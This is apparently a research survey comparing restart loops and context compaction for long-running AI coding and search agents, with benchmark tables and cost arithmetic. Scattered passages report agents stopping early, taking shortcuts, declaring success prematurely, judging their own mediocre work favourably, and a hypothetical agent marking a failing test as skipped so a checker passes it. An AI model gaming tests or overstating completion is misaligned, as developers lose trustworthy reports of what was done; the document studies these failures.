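In December 2025 Anthropic released a plugin for Claude Code named after Huntley's technique. The developer types one command with a prompt, a completion phrase and a maximum number of iterations. When Claude tries to finish, Claude Code runs a small script called a stop hook, which blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (Wojcik, 2026) quotes the script's source code. Every iteration runs in the same session, so the context keeps growing.

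Dex objects that the plugin "misses the key point of ralph", which is to split the work into small pieces that each get an independent context window. Pocock (2026), in *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*, gives the example of a session whose context is about 20% full after the first task, 35% after the second and 50% after the third. Pocock thinks models start to get worse at around 40%. However, the harm from the plugin's growing context depends on the model, and a percentage is a poor guide to it. 40% of a 200,000-token window is 80,000 tokens, while 40% of a million-token window is 400,000, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's retrieval test at about 400,000 tokens.

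*Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, which covers a discussion between Huntley and Dex, adds that the plugin loses critical context because it relies on automatic compaction. Repeating the prompt partly remedies this by restoring the original instructions whenever Claude tries to stop. But if the session compacts mid-iteration, the agent may have only a summary of those instructions until it next tries to stop.

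Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin's official page, recommends the plugin for well-defined projects with automatic tests, where Claude can learn from "test failures and previous attempts". Both versions keep the project files and Git history, but in a single session the agent can also see what it tried and why it failed, whereas a new instance sees this only if an earlier one wrote it down. Seeing earlier attempts should help most when every iteration works on the same hard problem. Huntley's loop usually takes a new item each time, so the details of the last item are mostly clutter. The two sides seem to disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind.

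Dex also found faults unrelated to the shared context. The plugin failed in cryptic ways unless the developer turned off permission checks. Deleting its state file before stopping the loop broke Claude Code in that project until the developer disabled the plugin.

Neither side has much evidence. Dex and Huntley compared the two versions in a livestream on January 1, 2026, but Dex wrote about it five days later without having yet evaluated which of the resulting programs, if any, worked. The plugin has 196,527 installs, which shows that it is popular but not that it works better.

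### Compaction written as a handoff

Compaction in Codex looks a lot like a restart. *feat: context compaction*, the code change that introduced it, describes four steps:

1. Codex stops the model when the context gets too large.
2. It asks the model for a summary.
3. It combines the summary with all the user's earlier messages.
4. It starts the model again "from a clean conversation" that contains only this text.

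A later version keeps only the most recent user messages, up to 20,000 tokens, so the original request can drop out of a long session.

*reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction* prints the prompt for the second step. Like the *RECAP* prompt, it asks for a handoff summary, in this case for "another LLM that will resume the task". Codex then introduces the summary with a passage that begins "Another language model started". The summary is therefore presented as another model's work, although the same model may have written it. This could make the model more likely to question the summary, but neither source tests that.

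If an instance ends when the harness discards its context, this kind of compaction ends one instance and starts another. SelfCompact, which keeps only the original question and a summary, does the same. Trimming the oldest 20% of messages is also called compaction, but it leaves most of the context in place, so the same instance continues.

A handoff still differs from a restart loop in some ways. The agent writes the whole handoff summary at once, when its context is longest and it is most likely to overlook something. In a restart loop, the notes build up during the work, and a developer can correct them between runs. Following a Ralph prompt, the new instance also searches the code and chooses what to do, while a handoff summary already lists the next steps. A developer could remove most of these differences by having each instance in a restart loop write a full summary just before it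 exits.

Other harnesses carry over more text or change which model writes it. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, Claude Code adds the five most recently accessed files to the compacted context. A restarted agent might well open the same files, but it would choose them itself. UK AISI's Inspect lets a developer have a different model write the summary. That model didn't make the decisions it describes, but it learns about them from a conversation full of the first model's reasoning.

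OpenAI's encrypted compaction may work in much the same way. According to the reverse-engineering page, OpenAI's server decrypts the item into a plain-text summary, puts the handoff passage in front of it and adds the new messages. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and Bolin's account suggests that the item preserves something richer than a summary.

### Goal modes

A goal mode holds one objective fixed while the rest of the session grows and compacts. Codex and Claude Code both have one, which the user starts with the command `/goal`. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the Codex mode as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. But it keeps the conversation from one turn to the next, so it is closer to Anthropic's plugin. (A turn runs from a prompt to the agent's closing reply.)

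*Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) explains that Codex stores the objective in a database outside the conversation. If a turn ends and the goal is still active, Codex can start another turn with a continuation prompt that repeats the objective. The model can mark the goal as complete, but has no tool for rewording the goal to match what it has done.

The continuation prompt also tells the model to check the objective against evidence, such as changed files or test results, before declaring success. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the example of reducing the delay at an online checkout to under 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests. If the agent only reduces the delay from 180 to 135 milliseconds, it keeps working. To prevent endless loops, Codex doesn't start another turn automatically if the last continuation made no tool calls. It also stops when the goal's token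 budget runs out.

Storing the objective safely doesn't guarantee that the model sees it. One Codex user reported that mid-turn compaction dropped the continuation prompt, including its instruction to check the work before finishing, even though the database still held the objective. When the user changed Codex to restore the prompt after such compactions, the agent declared success too early much less often.

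The forum post *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction* describes a similar problem. The agent kept doing technical work and called components complete without the final checks the user wanted. Starting a fresh, narrow task worked better than continuing the compacted one. The user asked whether Codex keeps a fixed objective outside the conversation, which is what goal mode is supposed to do. This is one person's experience, and the fresh task may have gone better partly because it was narrower.

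Claude Code's goal mode uses a stop hook, like the plugin, but doesn't simply resend the prompt. After each turn, a separate small model receives the user's exact condition (up to 4,000 characters) and the conversation so far. It classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet. If the condition isn't yet met, Claude continues with the small model's reason as guidance. By Anthropic's description, Claude receives only this reason, not the condition again.

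The small model can't open files or run commands, so it judges only from what Claude has put in the conversation. Suppose the condition in the login repair is that all the login tests pass. If Claude has marked the supposedly flaky test to be skipped, the test output may show no failures, and the small model could accept it. Anthropic recommends stating what must not change along the way. A rule against skipping tests would help here, but the user has to think of it in advance.

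Claude Code restores an unfinished goal when the user resumes the session, but deletes the goal when the user starts a new conversation with `/clear`. Restarting with a clean context therefore requires another way to pass on the objective.

### Worker agents

An agent can also give part of its work to a worker (called a subagent in Huntley's loop). The worker may use tens of thousands of tokens in its own context, so the main agent's context grows more slowly and needs compaction less often. Claude Code's dynamic workflows do this on a larger scale, with a coordinating session that launches workers for specific tasks.

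The main agent writes the worker's assignment, and the worker writes back a result. The worker may never see the user's words, so the main agent's misunderstandings can reach it through the assignment. A worker asked why the login test fails has a fair chance of finding the bug with tokens that expire in the same second, but a worker asked to confirm that the test is flaky starts with the main agent's mistaken belief. The worker's report gives the main agent a conclusion but usually not the evidence, much as a summary would.

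A worker can also be useful because it hasn't seen the main agent's reasoning. For example, a reviewer that receives only the user's request and the finished code has to judge whether they match. This works only if the main agent or the harness passes on the request without rewriting it.

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares dynamic workflows with the two goal modes and a Ralph loop on long coding tasks. It counts restarts and compactions together as "context-budget rounds". For each run, it adds the number of times the harness launched the agent to the number of context segments that compaction created. This measures how often an agent gets a fresh token budget, but doesn't measure what the agent keeps from its earlier context. The Ralph loop's count also includes compactions, because an instance in a restart loop can still fill its window if its item is too large.

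### Managed Agents and the recoverable log

In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for long tasks, the old conversation can still be retrieved after compaction. The `getEvents()` function returns any part of the stored session log by position, such as the events just before a particular action.

With this log, an agent whose summary labels a test flaky could look up the two test runs behind that label, but it has no obvious reason to look if it accepts the label. Anthropic says the "brain", its term for Claude and the harness together, can query the log, so a developer could program the harness to fetch the evidence automatically. The developer would still have to decide which claims need checking, and selecting events by position is awkward unless something records where the evidence is.

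The log also lets the software restart without clearing the agent's context. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the session's log and resumes from the last event. The model can then receive the same context as before, including any mistaken conclusions in it. A Ralph loop, by contrast, restarts the program to discard that context.

Managed Agents lets developers choose between restarting and compacting. The harness can filter or rearrange logged events before the model sees them, so the same log could support a nearly complete replay, a summary, or a new instance that gets only the user's request.

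### StateM

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) borrows much from restart loops but does not clear the session. The program guides an agent through phases such as planning, execution and review. A file called a runbook gives the instructions for each phase and the checks the agent must pass before leaving it. StateM records the current phase and the history of earlier ones outside the context.

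In their example runbook, the agent starts by reading the task description, the progress file and any notes on the project's architecture, much as a new instance in a restart loop would. When it enters each phase, it receives that phase's instructions again, which puts them at the end of its context without removing anything earlier.

The runbook tells the agent not to use `/clear` in normal work. It has a separate compaction phase, which the agent enters only after a complete review, if more work remains and the context is full of old attempts or noisy output. The agent makes sure that the progress file and history contain the facts it will need, compacts the session, and then queries StateM for the current phase and what has happened so far. Compacting after a review avoids interrupting a calculation, which might happen if a token threshold triggered compaction. The agent then returns to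 planning, not to the opening phase, so the runbook doesn't explicitly tell it to reread the task description.

StateM did very well on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each agent attempted five times. BusinessBench, a set of office and software tasks, is a better measure of how StateM performs on new tasks.

| Model and test | Without StateM | With StateM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.1% | 92.1% |
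| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1, same runbook | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, BusinessBench, tasks not used in development | 84.7% | 85.2% |

The score for GPT-5.6 Sol falls to 94.4% without four successes that the researchers agree should not count. They had developed the runbook with GPT-5.5 on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, so the large gains partly reflect rules that suit those tasks. After they adapted it to DeepSeek, that model scored 88.1%. On BusinessBench, where they wrote a separate runbook for each type of task, the average gain on new tasks was only about half a point. They didn't compare StateM with a version that clears the session, so we can't tell from these results whether keeping the conversation helped.

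Some of StateM's checks run a command, such as a test, and don't depend on the agent's opinion. Others are checklists that the agent fills in itself. One item is whether the implementation matches the plan, which can be true even if the plan rests on a misreading of the task. Qin, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent can become overconfident in its early interpretation and go on reasoning in a context that its own decisions have shaped. They suggest separate agents with different roles and different views of the context, but leave this for later work.

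### The six cases compared

Restarting and compacting differ most clearly in how much of the old conversation remains in the context when the agent continues. Rereading the original instructions doesn't distinguish them, because the plugin and Codex's goal mode both repeat those instructions without a restart. In all six cases, as in a Ralph loop, an agent writes at least some of the text that later steps depend on.

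| Design | Who writes the carried text | How much carries over | Original instructions read again word for word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph plugin | the agent | the whole conversation, until it compacts | yes, whenever the agent tries to stop |
| Codex compaction | the user and the agent | recent user messages and a summary | only if they are still among the user messages that Codex keeps |
| Goal modes | the user sets the goal; the agent writes the rest | the goal and the conversation, which compacts when long | Codex: the goal, at each continuation; Claude Code: by the small model that checks the work |
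| Worker agents | the main agent writes the assignment, the worker the result | an assignment and a short result | only if the main agent or harness passes them on |
| Managed Agents | the user, the agent and its tools, through the log | whatever the harness selects | if the harness includes them |
| StateM | the agent writes notes and summaries; StateM records the phases | the conversation until it compacts, then a summary, notes and history | the task at the start; the phase instructions at every phase |

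## Measured results and costs of the two designs

Anthropic has used both designs for long runs in which Claude builds a complete application. It began with restarts and switched to compaction when a new model came out.

### Anthropic's move from restarts to compaction

The restarts were meant to address context anxiety, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early near its context limit, which compaction alone didn't fix. Anthropic's only explanation is that a compacted agent doesn't get a clean slate. It may also matter that a compacted session fills up again and approaches the limit many times, while an instance that builds one feature and exits may never get near it.

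Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so Anthropic replaced the restarts, which it later called "dead weight", with one continuous session and automatic compaction. With the next model, Opus 4.6, it also stopped telling the agent to build one feature at a time. The Opus 4.6 agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

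This shows that one company's model had a particular fault, that restarts worked around it, and that the next model mostly didn't need them. Anthropic hasn't published completion rates for either design with either model. It also dropped the restarts from a harness that had gained a planning agent and a testing agent, so we can't tell from the quality of the later applications what the change in context handling did. In Anthropic's one cost comparison, the new harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent and built a much better video game maker, but that comparison tests the extra agents. An agent that no longer stops early could still carry a mistaken belief through every compaction.

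### Cursor's fresh starts

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, still relied on restarts in January 2026. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of its agents wrote more than a million lines of code over close to a week to build a web browser from scratch. Planning agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents each completed one task at a time. At the end of each cycle, a judging agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin credits this structure with keeping any single agent from getting tunnel vision, but adds that the system still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision".

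Lin also found that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic says had mostly lost its context anxiety, tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2. Both accounts can be true, since a model can stop early for reasons other than a nearly full context, but together they suggest that reducing context anxiety didn't eliminate early stopping in general.

Cursor didn't test the same system with compaction in place of fresh starts, and it introduced fresh starts at the same time as a new division of labor. In February it opened a long-running agent based on this research to customers, according to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026). Both companies' accounts concern models now about a year old.

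### LoopsBench

*LOOPSBENCH*, published in August 2026, comes closer to a comparison because it includes a Ralph loop. Li, Fang and colleagues built 112 long coding tasks from university programming projects, the histories of open-source projects, and series of research papers that build on one another. Each task is divided into units that depend on earlier ones, with over 5,300 units across all tasks. An agent solves a task only if every test passes at the end, including the tests for units it finished early.

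| Run | Model, judging by the run's name | Tasks solved | Rate | Contexts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | Opus 4.8 | 27 of 112 | 24.11% | 98.0 |
| Codex goal mode | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 102 | 20.59% | 32.8 |
| Claude Code goal mode | Opus 4.6 | 18 of 102 | 17.65% | 34.7 |
| Ralph loop | Opus 4.7 | 8 of 102 | 7.84% | 13.2 |

The table doesn't show which design is better. Each run used a different model, and Li, Fang and colleagues say it isn't a controlled comparison. The dynamic workflows were also given ten more tasks than the others. If the other runs used a subset of the same tasks, the workflows solved between 17 and 27 of the shared 102, depending on how many of the extra ten they solved. At the low end, they would be behind both goal modes.

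The Ralph result is hard to interpret. Ralph ran on a newer model than Claude Code's goal mode did, so a weaker model probably doesn't explain the result. Ralph also went through far fewer contexts per run than the others, which suggests that it did less work on each task, but the paper gives no reason for this. It wasn't a pure restart design either, because an instance could compact its context before it exited.

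The paper's main experiments include another kind of restart, called outer continuation. When the agent stops, the benchmark launches it again in a fresh session, for three rounds by default. The new session gets the old workspace, including the code, commits, and any plan or tests the agent wrote, and an updated statement of the remaining work, but not the old conversation. Outer continuation raised the share of tasks solved by Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from 16.96% (19 tasks) to 25.00% (28 tasks), the best result in the paper. Every other model that solved any tasks improved too.

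But the agents with outer continuation also got extra sessions, so the gain measures the effect of sending an agent back to work after it stops. Telling the same session to carry on might have helped as much. The best result and the Ralph run both appear to have used Opus 4.7, which suggests that details of the harness can matter more than whether it restarts.

Li, Fang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.7 three complete attempts at each task, each with outer continuation, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the rate only from 25.00% to 26.79%. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks still unsolved by then were the hardest, but building on existing files seems to help more in this benchmark than starting over.

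### Summarizing or discarding on search tasks

Evidence from web research is better controlled, because several teams have changed only how the agent shortens its context. Many of them use BrowseComp, a set of questions that can take hundreds of searches to answer. They compare a summary with "discard-all", in which the harness deletes the history and the agent starts again from the question. This is a restart without a handoff file, and since a research agent typically leaves no project files, the new attempt has very little to build on.

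*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with a 128,000-token window, found that discarding the context worked clearly better than summarizing it. More than 20% of the test cases overflowed the window, and the model scored 51.4% when the harness did nothing about the overflow. Summarizing when the context reached 80% of the window raised the score to as much as 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps. Discard-all reached 67.6%, about the same as running several independent attempts and keeping the shortest, but with far fewer steps.

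Two newer studies repeated the comparison with other models. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models and allowed each up to 400 turns per question. *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash and shortened the context at 64,000 tokens. The table gives BrowseComp scores from both studies and from Xia and colleagues, whose averages over three benchmarks appear earlier.

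| Study | Model | No shortening | Summary | Discard | What the discard leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 60.2% | 67.6% | no tool calls or results |
| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5% | 48.5% | 58.0% | only the question |
| | Tongyi-DR-30B | 48.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | only the question |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% | only the question |
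| Su and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.8% | 71.7% | 71.3% | the most recent turns |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 46.6% | 44.6% | the agent's own text, the latest tool result |
| | GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% | the agent's own text, the latest tool result |

Both methods beat letting the context grow in every row. Discarding did best in the studies where it removed the most. This fits the idea that a clean start helps a research agent, but the studies also differ in their models and thresholds. In the SelfCompact experiments, however, summarizing did better than discarding everything except the question. Those agents spent less per question after a discard than after a summary, so they may not have made much use of their fresh attempts.

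The *AgentSwing* rows probably exaggerate discard-all's lead over summarizing. GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the summaries, even for the other two models, and a stronger summarizer might have narrowed the gap. Across the study's three benchmarks, discard-all beat summarizing in seven of nine comparisons.

### Why starting over can help

Starting over gives a research agent another try. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, describes discard-all as forcing the model to reason from scratch until it finds an answer it can verify. On 200 BrowseComp questions, discard-all scored 66.0%, ahead of summarizing. The ranking of the methods closely followed the number of steps the agents took. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) adds that an overflowing context often means the agent chose a poor search plan early. Discard-all raised that system's scores by about ten points on both the English and Chinese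 versions of BrowseComp, though the comparison didn't include summarizing.

Feng and colleagues write the chance of success as

P(success) = η × ρ,

where η is the chance that the agent gives any answer before its turns run out, and ρ is the chance that an answer, once given, is right. A short context makes each attempt less likely to finish but makes its answer more reliable. If each attempt finishes with probability p, then N attempts finish with probability

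η = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.2, one attempt gives an answer 20% of the time, and five attempts give at least one answer 67% of the time. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overestimates the chance of getting an answer if the model tends to make the same bad start each time.

To compare the methods on harder questions, they looked only at those where every method had to shorten the context.

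| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summary | 35 | 33 | 54 | 248 |
| | Discard-all | 35 | 16 | 71 | 297 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Summary | 22 | 50 | 1 | 132 |
| | Discard-all | 24 | 16 | 33 | 268 |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | Summary | 9 | 26 | 10 | 216 |
| | Discard-all | 9 | 2 | 34 | 341 |

The two methods solved almost the same number of hard questions. Discard-all's overall lead must therefore come mostly from questions where at least one method finished without shortening anything, and some of that lead could be chance. The large difference was in how the methods failed. With every model, agents that started over gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as agents with summaries, but they more often gave no answer and used more turns. Benchmarks count wrong and missing answers alike as failures, but a user who might act on the answer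 would usually prefer no answer to a wrong one.

One run shows how a summary can lead to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper and had just found a good clue after spending many turns on wrong candidates. The summary kept the leading wrong candidate. Discard-all removed the clue, and the model went back to a broad search. A third method, which kept only the last few turns, kept the clue and led to the correct answer.

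Feng and colleagues' AgentSwing tries all three methods at each renewal, runs each for three more turns, and lets the model pick the most promising. It scored 60.0% to 62.5% on BrowseComp, above any single method for all three models. When the pick was random, the two models tested this way scored 51.0% and 56.5%. The best way to renew a context therefore seems to depend on what is in it. *GLM-5* (2026) also found that a mixture works well. Its agent kept only recent turns and discarded everything once even those grew too long. This beat discard-all alone at every compute budget and reached 75.9%.

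### Where neither method helps much, or a summary wins

The near tie in Su and colleagues' BrowseComp results extends to the average across their four text benchmarks, where summarizing scored 73.1% and discarding 73.7%. They ran each question three times with the same model, harness and threshold. On two benchmarks that require searching for and inspecting images, both methods did worse than keeping the full history. Summarizing scored 24.0% and 21.0%, discarding 24.7% and 21.8%, and the full history 27.3% and 23.3%. The agents need details from images they have already seen, and neither a text summary nor an empty context preserves those details.

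Starting over also has limited value when an answer requires a long chain of findings. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a set of harder search questions, tested summaries and discard-all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best combination was discard-all plus a check that the answer met every condition in the question. It raised the score by 6.8 points to only 16.82%, whereas the same methods had gained 14.03 points on BrowseComp.

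Outside search, a record of past actions can matter a lot. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that itemizes expense reports by filling in forms. With its full history, the agent itemized the expenses completely in 71.0% of cases. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised this to 79.0%. Adding a short summary of the earlier work raised it to 91.6% and used 3.4% more tokens. The summary listed the forms the agent had opened and what it had already entered. Without the summary, the agent more often stopped before the report was complete.

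Forgetting earlier work does less harm to a research agent after a failed search than to an agent filling in forms, which has to keep track of what it has already changed. A coding agent falls between the two because its edits remain in the project, and in *CompAct-Bench* those edits were often enough for a new attempt to finish the task. None of these search experiments gave the new attempt a handoff file, so they provide little evidence about a Ralph loop with a good plan and progress log.

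### What each design costs in tokens

Every step sends the whole context again, so the total number of tokens read grows much faster than the context itself. If a context starts at c tokens and grows by d tokens per step, then n steps read

R = n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Take the agent from the earlier examples, which starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step. Over 80 steps in one context, it reads

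80 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 3,160 = 7.92 million tokens.

Most of that comes from the second term, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Dividing the work among four clean contexts of 20 steps each reduces the total to 3.12 million tokens read, or 780,000 per context. This assumes that the handoff file fits within the first 20,000 tokens of each context.

Now suppose the harness compacts the context every 20 steps to 24,000 tokens, made up of the original 20,000 and a 4,000-token summary. The model reads 780,000 tokens over the first 20 steps and 860,000 over each later group of 20. It also reads contexts of 60,000, 64,000 and 64,000 tokens to write the three summaries. The total is 3.55 million tokens, less than half as many as with the single context but 14% more than with the restarts.

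The restarts keep this advantage only if each new instance starts work quickly. If each of the three later instances spends two extra steps working out where the task stands, the total rises to 3.49 million. With three extra steps it reaches 3.68 million, which is more than the total for compaction. If the old instance also needs a step to write the handoff file, two extra steps per new instance are enough to remove the advantage. A Ralph prompt has each instance read the specifications and the plan and search the code before writing anything, which could easily take more steps than that. A compacted agent may need some of the same steps, though, if its summary leaves out something important.

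### How caching changes the costs

Providers charge less for the opening text of a request if it exactly matches the start of a recent one. Suppose these cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The provider then charges full price for each step's 2,000 new tokens and a tenth of that rate for the rest. The last column converts the totals into the equivalent number of full-price tokens, assuming that none of the starting context is cached at each renewal. It leaves out the model's output, which costs extra in every design.

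| Design | Tokens read | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One context, 80 steps | 7.92 million | 0.95 million |
| Four clean contexts, no extra steps | 3.12 million | 0.52 million |
| Compaction every 20 steps | 3.55 million | 0.58 million |
| Four clean contexts, three extra steps in each later one | 3.68 million | 0.59 million |

With caching, the single context costs 1.8 times as much as the four clean ones, down from 2.5 times. Restarts still lose their advantage over compaction at about three extra steps, because caching makes the extra steps and the summaries cheaper by similar proportions.

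With caching, frequent renewals can raise the cost. With 16 contexts of five steps, the agent would read only 1.92 million tokens, but the cost would be 0.60 million, more than with four contexts, because the provider would charge full price for each of the 16 starting contexts. The increase is smaller if the new context begins with the same instructions as the old one and the provider still has them in its cache.

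Deleting a little old text at every step is worse. *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that this sliding window can invalidate the cache, because the text after each deletion moves and the model has to process it again. If the agent in the example keeps its context at 40,000 tokens this way, it reads 3.09 million tokens, about as many as with four clean contexts. But even with its first 20,000 tokens cached throughout, it pays for about 1.6 million, far more than if it had never deleted anything.

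Shorter contexts can still save money. In tests by Su and colleagues, agents used 1.03 to 1.65 million uncached tokens per question when they let context grow freely, 0.66 to 1.24 million when they summarized it, and 0.62 to 1.01 million when they discarded it. Discarding used fewer tokens than summarizing on three of the four text benchmarks.

The number of steps an agent takes can matter as much as the cost of each step. In the *AgentSwing* runs, discard-all tended to use fewer tokens but more turns than the other methods. Su and colleagues compared agents that saw only recent turns with agents that also saw the older history, converted to images. The second group used 20% fewer tokens and 17% fewer turns because it repeated fewer searches. Each search can also carry a separate fee. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.5 averaged 69 tool calls per question when Xia and colleagues summarized its history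 at a set length, and 21 when they discarded old tool results. Accuracy was slightly higher with discarding.

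## How an earlier framing survives inside a compacted session

An agent can work cheaply and steadily while acting on a mistaken belief, such as the one about the flaky test in the login repair. There is a plausible argument that compaction keeps such beliefs alive. It has three premises:

1. A model tends to follow what it has already written, including its errors.
2. The model that writes the summary is still reading that text.
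3. After compaction, the agent treats the summary as fact and no longer sees the evidence behind it.

If all three hold, the framing stays in the context after the evidence for it is gone. In the login repair, the summary would keep the "flaky" label but omit the two test runs it was based on, so the resumed agent couldn't check the label without repeating the investigation.

### Models and their own earlier text

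Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly. The researchers then wrote false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the new answer count as wrong.

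Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so its length wasn't hurting them, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for sums, but an agent in the middle of a long repair can't ignore its earlier conclusions without redoing most of the work. The result is therefore reassuring about careless slips in current models, but less clearly so about beliefs formed earlier in a session.

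*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines how models' early assumptions affect their later answers. In its experiments, a simulated user revealed a complete instruction in pieces, at most one per turn. In one math problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on those answers. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

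On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried restating everything at the end.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message with all the pieces | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Only a single message with all the pieces | 90.9 | 84.4 |

Restating the pieces recovered about half of the loss. The rest came back only when the old conversation was absent, even though the model had all the information together in both cases. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. An ordinary compaction summary might not help as much, because it includes the model's conclusions as well as what the user said.

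The loss persists in 2026 models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the experiment and found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164. Three other models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) lost 0.193 to 0.224. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with document search, and the best model, Luna, still lost 5.4 points on average. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31%, but its training method recovered 75% to 100% of the gap, so the weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in language models.

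Most of this loss must come from something other than the model's own replies, perhaps from the information being spread over several messages. Li, Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which is about a seventh of the average loss.

The average effect is small, but there are large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the model's earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations and broke 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required tool calls and fell by 0.133 on coding, where the earlier drafts may have been useful. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When the researchers edited single replies and reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 72%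 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, a model's earlier text clearly misleads it in some conversations and helps it in others.

### A summary written from inside the conversation

The model usually writes the summary with the whole conversation in its context, so any influence the old text has on the model also affects the summary. The compaction prompt usually requires more than an account of events. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. Each compaction therefore gives the model a chance to restate its view of the task.

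An agent that compacts its own context is unlikely to criticize the framing it has been working under. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it, even when it is obviously mediocre. A separate evaluating agent was also lenient at first, finding real problems and then talking itself into approving the work. But making that agent skeptical was much easier than making the working agent self-critical. A compaction prompt typically doesn't ask for an evaluation at all.

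Summaries may also favor a framing over the evidence against it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression first discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions to rules, and keeps the broader pattern. For example, a summary might keep "this test is flaky" but drop the detail that the test fails only when two login tokens expire in the same second, which would show that the label is wrong.

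Min and Chen measured how much of a summary has a traceable source. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and wrote 667 summaries using the OpenClaw agent's compaction prompt. An entry counted as supported if a tool result or the previous summary established it.

| Section of the summary | Entries without support |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
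| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Work still to do | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

These shares are upper limits, because the model that labeled the entries tended to miss real support. Most unsupported entries were also harmless. About 91% were correct, compared with 92% of supported ones, and a sensible plan often has no source in a tool result.

Under this definition of support, an unfounded claim in one summary counts as supported in the next, because the previous summary is now its source. It would be hard to define support differently, since the original history is gone from the context by then and neither the labeling model nor the agent can check the claim against it.

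### How the resumed agent uses the summary

In *RECAP*, Jiang and colleagues put the summary into the new context as a user message, so it has the same role as the user's own requests. Some developers have noticed the risk that the model will treat the summary as instructions. According to Min and Chen, the Hermes agent puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background instead.

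Min and Chen traced 35 failed AppWorld runs to the action that caused each failure, after excluding nine runs of a faulty task. In 29 of the 35, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported only 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22. In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

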